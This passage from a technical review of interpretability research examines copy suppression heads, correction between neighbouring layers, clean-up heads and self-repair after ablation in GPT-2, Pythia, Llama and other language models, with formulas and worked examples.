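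Some of the remainder could still be unrelated work. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied all 144 heads of GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal vectors into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features for copy suppression, which supports the 2023 account without relying on the same matrices. They also inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles, so a head with a single main role would be unusual in this model.

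### How prediction strength sets the suppression

The two matrices explain why L10H7 provides negative feedback. Suppose that the stream at "and" contains the unembedding vector of "love" with strength $w$. The attention score of the earlier "love" rises by some amount $\kappa$ for each unit of $w$, and $\kappa$ is positive because the diagonal of the query-key matrix is large. If the head gives the word a share $A$ of its attention, it lowers the logit by $\nu A$, where $\nu$ is the size of the negative diagonal entry in the output-value matrix. With the other attention scores and the normalisation held fixed, the contribution $s = -\nu A$ changes with the prediction as follows:

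$$\frac{ds}{dw} = -\,\nu\,\kappa\,A\,(1-A)$$

The gain near the clean value is therefore $g = \nu\kappa A(1-A)$. It is positive whenever the head gives the word some but not all of its attention, so a stronger prediction leads to more suppression. In an invented example with $\nu = 3$, $\kappa = 1$ and an initial attention of 0.20, the head lowers the logit by 0.6. Raising $w$ in steps of one increases the attention to 0.40, 0.65 and 0.83, and the suppression to 1.2, 1.9 and 2.5. Further steps add less and less because the suppression cannot exceed 3.

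The gain depends on both the head's attention and the text. It is highest when the word receives half of the attention and falls towards zero as that share approaches none or all. In this prompt, L10H7 cannot suppress the right answer, "war", through this mechanism, however strongly the model predicts it, because there is no earlier "war" to attend to. It could do so in a longer passage that had already mentioned a war.

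In the name-task experiments described above, McDougall and colleagues changed what L10H7's query receives from the name movers, and the results support this causal direction. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach on this task respond roughly linearly to the signal, always in the opposing direction. This could still fit an S-shaped curve like the one above, which can look linear over a short range.

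The account does not predict how much the head suppresses a copied word. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain precisely when the head becomes active in different contexts, or how strongly. The unexplained part of the query is one obstacle, because it changes the attention in ways that $w$ does not capture.

### Why a model might have such a head

L10H7 makes the model slightly better on average. Removing its direct effect raised the loss by 0.0102 from a little over 3.03, while cutting its paths through later components raised it by only 0.0016. The head harmed almost as many predictions as it helped, though most heads in the last three layers also harm more than a quarter of predictions.

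McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces the head, and they describe all three as speculative.

The first explanation is that the head curbs overconfidence. Once a model gives a word a probability of 0.99, greater certainty barely reduces the loss if the word is right and raises it a lot if the word is wrong. Most heads concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but L10H7 spreads it out more than any other head. It also reduces the model's overconfidence, measured by comparing predicted probabilities with how often the predictions come true. However, the paper also says that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident. This is hard to reconcile with the previous result, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. Even if the head does reduce overconfidence, that could be a side effect of suppressing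 copied words.

The second theory is that the head corrects naive copying. Many words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn a crude rule of repeating them. A later head may learn to suppress the repetition where it would be wrong. The researchers proposed examining models partway through training to see whether suppression develops together with copying.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides evidence of this kind from three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Early in training, the models go through a phase in which they prefer "John", the repeated and wrong name, to "Mary". At that point a group of heads already copies the repeated name, while the head that later suppresses it is nearly inactive. In the smallest model, this head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at the low point of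 this phase and 85% a thousand training steps later. Giving the early models the head's final weights closed 35% to 68% of the gap to their final performance.

Copying comes first and suppression then improves the result, which fits the theory. But Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying comes first, and the same order would fit a head that curbs overconfidence, since it would have little effect until something made the model overconfident. Their head also suppresses the wrong name, whereas L10H7 suppresses the right one in this task. They selected their head for its effect on the name task, so it may not be a general copy suppressor.

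The third theory is that suppression cancels a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A token's embedding goes straight into the residual stream, and the shared matrix means that it raises the logit of that same token, so the model starts with a tendency to repeat every token. This theory cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia models have separate matrices and still contain copy suppression heads, though weaker ones. It might explain why the strongest examples come from GPT-2 models.

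The head's failure to suppress function words doesn't help us choose between the theories. Words such as "of" have short unembedding vectors, so the model is less likely to predict them confidently or repeat them by accident. Seeing one in a text also gives little reason to expect it again. McDougall and colleagues also warn that the reason a head forms may differ from what it does in the finished model. For example, the head could have started suppressing related words after it formed.

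All three theories give a reason for suppression, but none explains why the model uses a whole head for it when the copying heads could copy less. The researchers say in their post that they are still unsure about this.

### The search in larger models

McDougall and colleagues worked out the mechanism in detail only in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the query-key test picked out two heads most clearly, and both were among the three that most oppose the right name in the name task. Pythia models also contained heads that suppress copied words.

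The 2024 published version of the paper adds two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression on ordinary text in both, most clearly in L26H28 of the smaller model and L30H24 of the larger, but the effects were much weaker than in GPT-2 small. Some heads suppressed copied words in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences. On the name task, the heads did not divide into a group that promotes the right name and a group that opposes it. The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread the work across more of them. When they projected head outputs onto unembedding vectors, no head they examined in other models gave as clean a result as L10H7.

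*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the weight tests with looser thresholds. It drew 2,048 tokens at random and counted how often a token's own entry was among the five most negative in its output-value column, and how often its own key ranked among the top five for its prediction. Each head's score was the lower of the two shares. One head in Pythia-410M and two in Pythia-12B reached 0.5, whereas L10H7's shares in the original tests were 0.85 and 0.96. Heads with weights suited to copy suppression therefore exist in a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. The tests do not establish that copy suppression is the main role of these heads. That would require an ablation on ordinary text, like the one that produced the 76.9% figure.

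## Suppression of earlier outputs in other models and during training

The searches in larger models were limited to attention heads that attend to a predicted word and lower its logit. Later components, including ones that are not attention heads, could also counteract the outputs of earlier ones in other ways.

### Opposing contributions to the logits

Opposition alone is very common. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the logit of the predicted token in eighteen models into contributions from single MLP neurons and single attention channels (each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels). In the median model, for every unit of net support, the components contribute about eight units in favour of the token and seven against it. In a model that Oskin trained with GPT-2 small's architecture, the opposing contributions are twenty times the net.

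These figures would suggest strong negative feedback if the opposition responded to the signal. To see whether it targets particular tokens, Oskin collected pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead the model to different confident predictions. The token that won at one position and lost at the other had almost the same ratio of negative to positive contributions as a random competitor from the model's top fifty. It lost because the winner had more support, by a median of three to five logits. Attention channels make up a fifth of all components in the GPT-2-sized model, and they carried a proportionate share of the opposing contributions. Much of the opposition was also constant for each component, so it does not meet the dependence condition.

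Oskin looked for circuits that suppress one particular token and found none. The test could easily miss a head like L10H7, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence on that head. Oskin measured channels one at a time, but a head's effect is the sum of 64 channels. The test also didn't require the losing token to appear earlier in the text, although copy suppression does. The losing token's net support stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs, but this doesn't rule out a suppressor, because one with a gain below 1 also leaves the net positive. The result shows that a large negative contribution is weak evidence of feedback, because almost any token receives many of them.

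### Correction between neighbouring layers

Patrawala and colleagues found a more systematic opposition between whole layers. They computed the cosine similarity between the vectors that two layers add to the residual stream at the same token, and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens. For adjacent layers, the average was about −0.2 in five of seven families of open models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). If the two vectors are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

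Chance is unlikely to explain the corrections. Two random vectors of 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Real layers use some directions more than others, so the researchers also made a comparison in which they drew each layer's vector independently from its actual outputs. A typical correction was still about three standard deviations from the value expected under this comparison.

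The opposition develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern at 5% of training. By 21%, adjacent layers in the middle of the network had begun to oppose each other, and the pattern then strengthened and spread to more layers.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show layer correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, may explain this, but they did not train otherwise identical models with and without dropout. The best-documented suppressor, L10H7, is in a GPT-2 model, so a head can suppress earlier outputs in a model without layer correction. Layer correction is strongest in the first two thirds of a model, whereas L10H7 and L11H10 are in the last two of twelve layers. Layer correction is therefore not simply copy suppression on a larger scale.

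Opposition in the residual stream also does not always affect the logits, because two vectors can cancel in directions to which the unembedding is nearly insensitive. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found that attention in models of GPT-2 small's size writes at 75 to 96 degrees to the final prediction at every layer.

### How the correction depends on the earlier layer

In the scaling experiment described earlier, Patrawala and colleagues measured the opposition by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so its nearly linear growth does not give the gain as defined above. Calculating the gain would require measuring how far the later layer's vector extends in the direction opposite the earlier one's. The correction began to weaken beyond double the normal size, so the response is roughly linear only over a limited range.

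The values of $\lambda$ from their other analysis do give gains, one for each direction. They come from the layer's *Jacobian* $J$, the matrix that approximates its response to a small change $\Delta$. Whether the response opposes the change depends only on the symmetric part of this matrix:

$$\Delta^{\top} J\,\Delta = \Delta^{\top}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\left(J + J^{\top}\right)\Delta$$

The layer opposes or reinforces changes along the eigenvectors of the symmetric part, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives the strength of that effect. A layer can also write something new while cancelling a signal, but the symmetric part leaves out any response at right angles to the change.

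In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative. This complicates the content condition, because a layer that damps most directions might also oppose an arbitrary disturbance. Comparing layer pairs is more informative. The clusters around −1 and 0.5 come from adjacent layers that oppose each other. In these pairs, the later layer cancels some of what the earlier one wrote and reinforces other parts, which a uniform reduction would not do. In adjacent layers that don't oppose each other, the eigenvalues for the strongest directions of the earlier layer's output cluster around zero.

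### Attention or MLPs

Whole-layer results cannot show whether attention heads do the correcting. When Patrawala and colleagues compared attention and MLP outputs separately, the attention outputs of different layers correlated positively. Each MLP's output opposed that of the previous layer's MLP and the attention output that preceded it. They conclude that MLPs do most of the correcting. Layer correction is therefore poor evidence that attention heads commonly suppress other heads.

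Individual heads could still be suppressors, because a layer's attention output is the sum of all its heads, and one head that opposes an earlier head can be masked by others that reinforce it. The results for attention and MLPs are only correlations. The scaling experiment changed the input to a whole layer and measured the whole layer's response, so it does not show which part of the layer responded.

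Attention may still influence what the MLPs correct. Patrawala and colleagues counted a correction whenever the similarity between adjacent layers fell below −0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged 12.4 corrections and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, also ranked near the top. Each additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text came with about one more correction per token. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it can use information about other words only if attention has brought it in. Attention in an earlier layer could have done this, however, so the correlation does not show that attention in the correcting layer is involved.

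### Why layers might correct each other

Patrawala and colleagues interpret their results with a *propose-and-reject* hypothesis, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the first two. The hypothesis fits the mixture of cancelled and reinforced directions and the larger number of corrections in longer texts, but the researchers say they did not explicitly test it. A test would have to identify the features in the cancelled directions and check whether they were wrong in context.

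Normalisation could be a simpler explanation for part of this correction. Most of these models rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP computation, so the length of the stream's vector does not affect either computation. A layer might write too much so that its contribution has an effect, and the next layer might then trim the excess. Two observations suggest that this is not the full explanation. The later layer reinforces some directions, whereas trimming an excess should reduce them all. The correction also occurs in Gemma 2, which normalises the outputs of attention and MLPs as well as their inputs, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only the outputs.

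### Heads that erase another head's output

Gelu-4l, a transformer with four layers, has a clear case in which attention heads do the erasing. Head L0H2 writes a vector that seems to carry information about position in the text. To track how much of this vector $b$ is present in some other vector $a$, such as the stream at a later point or another head's output, researchers projected $a$ onto $b$:

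$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

For the residual stream, a projection ratio of 1 means that L0H2's output is fully present, and a ratio of 0 means that nothing remains along its direction. Across 300 prompts, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1 and fell to about 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those heads, L2H2 to L2H7, write in the opposite direction. Their summed projection ratios have a median of −0.903, so together they remove about 90% of L0H2's output.

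The *clean-up heads* erase in response to L0H2's output. When the researchers subtracted that output from the value inputs of the layer-2 heads, which determine what information a head moves, and left all other inputs unchanged, most of the erasure disappeared. If the attention pattern and normalisation stay fixed, the clean-up heads respond linearly, so doubling L0H2's signal would double the erasure. L10H7 responds differently, because a stronger prediction changes where it attends. The researchers did not test a disturbance of equal size that left L0H2's signal intact, so the experiment does not show whether the content condition is met.

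This behaviour may occur because space in the residual stream is limited. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might clear information that later layers no longer need. The gelu-4l experiments support the claim that clearing happens, but they do not show that later components use the freed directions.

Clean-up also makes *direct logit attribution* misleading, because this method ranks components by their direct effects as if each output stayed in the stream until the end. On four prompts chosen to expose the problem, L0H2 had a large direct effect in favour of the predicted token. In one, the model correctly predicted "bottom" after "either on the top or on the". But L0H2's direct effect hardly changed when the researchers fed that head unrelated text, whereas the effects of other high-scoring heads changed sharply. L0H2 wrote much the same vector whatever the text,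 and this vector happened to point towards "bottom".

The clean-up heads cancel most of this apparent support. Over roughly 30,000 positions, the researchers found a correlation of −0.716 between L0H2's direct effect and that of the part of the clean-up heads' output that comes from L0H2. The correlation with the direct effect of the clean-up heads' full output was only −0.159, possibly because these heads also have unrelated functions. A search for negative feedback that only correlates the direct effects of whole heads could therefore miss a strong dependence.

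### Copying and suppression during training

The order in which copying and suppression develop could show whether suppression is a response to copying. Dahiya and Blondin studied this order in Pythia models, which prefer the repeated name for a period early in training. They chose the head whose replacement most damaged the finished model's performance and traced it back to the point in that period when the model least often picked the correct name over the repeated one.

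| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy at that step | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Its attention to the second mention of the repeated name at that step | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| The same attention at the end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
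| Logit difference with the head's final weights | 0.849 | 1.876 | 0.984 |
| Share of the gap to the final logit difference closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

In Pythia-160M, the loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the window is not a general failure of the model. Nine more training runs of models this size, with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, all had such a window. The window concerns only the preference between the two names. At the low point of Pythia-160M, the most likely next token was neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

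To test for early copying, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that harmed performance at the low point and then measured their effect on separate prompts. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages over prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804, 0.285 and 0.381 in the three models, in order of size. In a second experiment, they changed only the information the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, so that it carried the other name. In Pythia-160M, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3. This is stronger evidence of copying than a harmful effect alone, because it shows that the heads copy whichever name they read.

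Placing the suppressor's final weights in the early model made the average logit difference positive at all three sizes. The final weights of eight random heads closed only between −5% and 11% of the gap, so the gain does not come from adding just any mature weights. Multiplying the immature head's output by sixteen in Pythia-160M raised the logit difference only from −0.753 to −0.535. The immature head hardly attended to the repeated name, so even its amplified output contained little of the information needed to suppress that name.

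In two other GPT-2 small models, trained independently at Stanford, suppression also developed after the preference for the repeated name. At step 1,500, both models already had this preference, but replacing the head that later became the suppressor had almost no effect. By the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other. The suppressors are L10H10 and L10H7. This L10H7 shares only its number with the head in OpenAI's model, since head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models.

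Training data may explain why copying comes first. Dahiya and Blondin trained ten two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of examples the right answer was the last symbol, and in the rest it was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on the exceptions before learning the rarer rule, so a common copying rule with rare exceptions is enough to produce the early failure. The experiment provides little evidence about attention heads, because the researchers did not examine how the models implement either rule.

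### Whether the suppressor responds to the copying heads

Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the mature suppressor depends on earlier computation. They replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with its output on a matching prompt without a repeated name. The suppressor's attention to the second mention of the name fell from 0.93 to 0.68 in Pythia-160M, from 0.34 to 0.16 in Pythia-410M and from 0.53 to 0.28 in Pythia-1B. When they changed only the direct path from that MLP to the suppressor, the attention did not change, so the information must pass through intermediate components, which the researchers did not identify.

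They report no experiment that changes the copying heads' output and measures how the suppressor responds. The intermediate components could include the copying heads, or they could be heads that only signal that a name has occurred before. In the second case, the suppressor would lower the repeated name's logit regardless of how strongly the copying heads promoted it, so it would fail the dependence condition.

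The heads' positions also limit the possible feedback. L8H9 can read only what layers 0 to 7 have written, and 12 of the 21 copying heads in Pythia-160M are in those layers. The corresponding numbers are 6 of 17 in Pythia-410M and 13 of 22 in Pythia-1B. Only other components could suppress the remaining copying heads' signals.

Later in training, replacing the copying heads no longer gives a large or consistent improvement. The heads may have stopped promoting the wrong name, or they may still promote it while the suppressor offsets the effect. In the second case, replacing them would also weaken the suppression, so the logit difference would barely change. Replacing the copying heads while holding the suppressor's output fixed would distinguish these explanations.

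## Why later components change when an earlier head is removed

*Self-repair* occurs when changes in later components or in the normalisation offset part of the damage from ablating a component. A suppressor that weakens when its target is removed would produce this result, but so would several mechanisms without negative feedback.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by subtracting the change in the head's own direct effect from the change in the correct token's logit:

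$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, the result is negative. Rushing and Nanda call this case downstream breakage, because later components perform worse without the head. The measure sums all downstream changes, so repair by some components can hide breakage in others.

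### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the model's top prediction. For each of the 32 layers, they replaced the output of the attention heads or of the MLP with its output on 15 other prompts. They expected each ablation to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it should also harm later layers that use the output, but for most layers and prompts the logit fell by less.

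McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 began to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLPs lowered the logit of the top prediction in the clean run, and lowered it less after the ablation. The researchers described this as negative feedback, or erasure.

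At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the lost direct effect best predicted the downstream response at attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response to removing that layer came from the MLPs, but later attention layers contributed more when the ablation was earlier in the network.

A simplified model from the same paper shows why ablation alone cannot separate the two mechanisms. Let $u$ be the input, let an early component write $x = u$, and let a later component add $f$, so that the output is $y = x + f$. Two choices of $f$ leave the output unchanged when an experimenter sets $x$ to zero:

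$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)} \qquad\qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(backup)}$$

With erasure the output is always 0, and with a backup it is always $u$. Before the ablation, the later component opposes the early one only with erasure.

Measurements of whole layers leave a similar ambiguity. An attention layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' direct effects, so it rises if a backup head starts contributing positively or if a suppressing head's contribution becomes less negative. The increase in layer 20's direct effect could therefore include either change.

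### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to individual heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and averaged the results over a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training data. For many heads, this reduced the model's output less than the head's direct effect would suggest. They found the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, mostly for heads in later layers.

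The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect on a token was a poor predictor of how far the logit would fall after ablation. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. The Hydra experiments had shown similar scatter, which Rushing and Nanda suspected was because removing whole layers was too drastic. The scatter persisted when they removed single heads, and they concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, and argue that self-repair occurs when ablation releases a coupling already active in the clean run.

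### A suppressor loses its target

If ablating an earlier head weakens the prediction of a word, a copy suppression head that responds to that prediction attends to the word less and lowers its logit less. This reverses part of the drop in the word's logit, although no component has taken over the ablated head's function.

On the task with Mary and John, McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair comes from this mechanism. They removed the name movers and compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The share of component $c$ is

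$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

By this measure, L10H7 and L11H10 account for the 39% mentioned earlier. McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of this to copy suppression, because the two heads lose their preference for the correct name when the name movers stop supplying it. The 39% is a share of the net repair, after subtracting the effects of components that make the damage worse, so it is not a share of all the changes. It applies to one task and to the removal of several strong heads at once, not to the removal of a typical head on ordinary text.

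Heads that don't fit the copy suppression pattern can also suppress less when earlier heads are removed. In a GPT-2 small model trained at Stanford, one head suppressed the correct name less after McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers. This head doesn't fit the pattern because, in the clean run, it attended equally to the correct name and to the second mention of the repeated name.

### A backup head takes over

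Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers write it, whereas negative heads attend to it more. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in the weights of GPT-2 small. For 141 names, they combined the matrix that determines what a name mover writes with the matrices that determine where a later head attends. When the name mover is removed, the backup heads therefore attend to the name more and copy it.

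It is still unclear what information keeps the backup heads inactive. Removing the part of the name movers' output along the correct name's unembedding vector changed most backup heads' contributions very little. These heads seem to depend mainly on something else in that output, so a strong prediction of "Mary" does not fully explain why they stay inactive.

The backup heads may be ordinary copying heads that act later than the name movers. On a wider range of text, Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads sometimes copy names even in the intact model. These heads also started copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This fits the *iterative inference* hypothesis, on which each layer reduces the error left in the prediction carried by the residual stream. On this view, the earliest head that can copy the name does so, and its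 output keeps later heads from copying it again.

An experiment on head L21H1 in GPT-2 medium gives this idea some support. When Rushing and Nanda added the head's own output to its input, its direct effect fell, and fell further when they added three or five times the output. However, the hypothesis doesn't cover every head. They report informally that induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair.

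An early explanation for backup heads was dropout during training, which would train a model to cope with missing components. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would have a similar effect.

Gong and colleagues developed a method for finding backup heads called *conditional co-ablation*. It measures how much the model's output distribution changes when they ablate a candidate head $u$, first with a chosen set of heads $S$ present and then with $S$ removed:

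$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change. A backup head gets a high score because removing it has a larger effect once the name movers are gone. A suppressor that weakens should get a negative score because there is less suppression left to remove. The score distinguishes these two kinds of head, which both raise the logit difference after an ablation.

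With the three name movers as $S$, the method ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best method that used only the intact model reached 66.5%. Gong and colleagues tested whether any comparable disturbance would reveal the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and change in the output. Removing these sets gave a success rate of only 40%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

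The backup heads' response also affects the answer. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the eight known backup heads at their clean outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the heads' combined direct effect. Adjustments by other components, such as L11H10, could explain the gap.

The method is less precise outside this well-studied circuit. In eleven of twelve tests on four groups of heads, the scores correlated positively with each head's measured contribution to repair, but the average correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. Using the method also requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

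### The final normalisation rescales what is left

The final normalisation can offset damage from an ablation even if no other component changes its output. Its divisor is proportional to the length of the residual stream, so if the ablation shortens the stream, the remaining contributions to the logits grow.

A stream with two dimensions can show the effect. Suppose the horizontal direction separates the right answer from the wrong one, and the vertical direction contains everything else. The clean stream is (6, 8), of which one head wrote (2, 0). Assume the logit difference is ten times the horizontal part divided by the stream's length.

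| | Stream | Length | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | (6, 8) | 10.00 | 6.00 |
| Head removed, divisor held at 10 | (4, 8) | 8.94 | 4.00 |
| Head removed, divisor recalculated | (4, 8) | 8.94 | 4.47 |

The head's direct effect is 2.00, but its removal lowers the logit difference by only 1.53. The other components' combined contribution has grown from 4.00 to 4.47 because of the smaller divisor. Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head whose output no later component reads:

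$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. In the example, $S/S'$ is 1.118, and the formula gives 0.118 × 6 − 1.118 × 2 = −1.53. The increase in the existing logits matters because a model's total logit is usually much larger than one head's share. Even a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a difference of 10 between two logits.

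Removing a head usually shortens the stream because components that support the same prediction tend to write in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Zero ablation can raise the correct token's logit even when the head had supported it. In the two-dimensional example, this would happen if the head had written mostly in the vertical direction.

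Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They treat this figure as rough, because dividing by a small direct effect gives extreme ratios. They therefore kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's ratio to between 0 and 100%. Because of that limit, the average may partly reflect how often rescaling exceeds the direct effect. The paper's discussion also calls the 30% a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

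Rescaling multiplies every direct effect by the same positive factor, so unlike a change in the components, it cannot reverse an effect's sign. If the residual stream's norm falls, a suppressor's contribution should become more negative. Removing the name movers instead raised L10H7's contribution from negative to slightly above zero, which rescaling cannot explain.

Ahmad and colleagues applied this reasoning to one neuron in each of three larger models. As they reversed the writer's signal, all three neurons went from opposing the answer to supporting it. Rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change. This low figure does not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because reversing a signal need not shorten the stream. If the writer's strength along its direction $\omega$ changes by $\Delta a$, the squared length of stream $h$ becomes

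$$\lVert h + \Delta a\,\omega \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\,\Delta a\,(h \cdot \omega) + \Delta a^2 \lVert \omega \rVert^2$$

The middle term is negative when the change points against the stream, but the last term is always positive and grows faster as the change gets larger. In the two-dimensional example, reversing the head's output to (−2, 0) shortens the stream to 8.25, but a reversed output five times as large, (−10, 0), brings it back to its original length of 10. Ahmad and colleagues therefore still recommend holding the divisor fixed in experiments that delete a component.

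When Gong and colleagues held the divisors at their clean values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, and the method's success rate rose from 94.1% to 98.3%. Rescaling had mainly made unrelated heads appear to grow in importance.

### MLP neurons stop erasing

MLP neurons can oppose an earlier head, as a suppressor head does, and stop when that earlier head is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. If the neuron responds to the earlier head's signal, this is negative feedback with the neuron as the suppressor.

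Researchers looked in the last MLP of Pythia-160M for neurons that erase less of the signal for the correct token when an earlier head is ablated. They replaced the output of L10H11, a head just before the MLP. On the tokens where the MLP repaired the most damage, they picked out the neuron whose contribution rose most. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the clean run and a less negative one after the ablation. The MLP as a whole almost always supported the correct token, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have hidden the erasure.

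A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP offset at least 10% of the direct effect of L30H8 in over 40% of cases. But different neurons do this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also change by small amounts that largely cancel out, so the top few can together repair more than the layer as a whole.

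The researchers chose these neurons for their response to the ablation, which weakens the evidence. Any disturbance that shuffles the neurons' activity will raise some contributions and lower others, and the largest rises will tend to come from neurons that started out negative. To show that the neurons respond to the head's signal, an experimenter would have to compare the ablation with an unrelated disturbance of equal size. The Hydra results are less open to this objection because they cover whole MLP layers instead of selected neurons.

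### Later components respond to an unfamiliar state

An ablation can also produce a combination of activations that never occurs on real text. When researchers remove the name movers, for instance, the signals that direct attention to "Mary" are still present, but the output of the heads that normally use them is missing. Training doesn't optimize the model's response to such a state. Rushing and Nanda warn that many cases of self-repair may be uninteresting side effects of this kind.

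Even realistic replacement values can produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside the disc although both coordinates are natural. The researchers also found that three common kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations in practice.

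Pushing activations outside their natural range is harmless if later components ignore the directions that changed. It is misleading if it activates pathways that the model does not use on real inputs and that can produce the expected answer by the wrong route. Researchers have no certain way to tell these two cases apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

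The replacement value can mislead later components, an effect that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls spoofing. To reduce it, the paper's method replaces a component's output with the constant that least damages the model's predictions. Zero, mean and resample ablation typically do much more damage than this constant, which suggests that a large part of their effect comes from the replacement rather than the lost information. Self-repair calculated from these ablations may therefore include later components' responses to the replacement.

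Language models can also reduce disturbances that their own components did not write. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers injected a vector into the residual stream and tracked it through later layers. Its strength along the original direction decayed exponentially, and the whole stream became more similar to the undisturbed one. This resembles negative feedback, but the decay alone does not show whether later layers oppose that vector's content or damp unfamiliar inputs in general.

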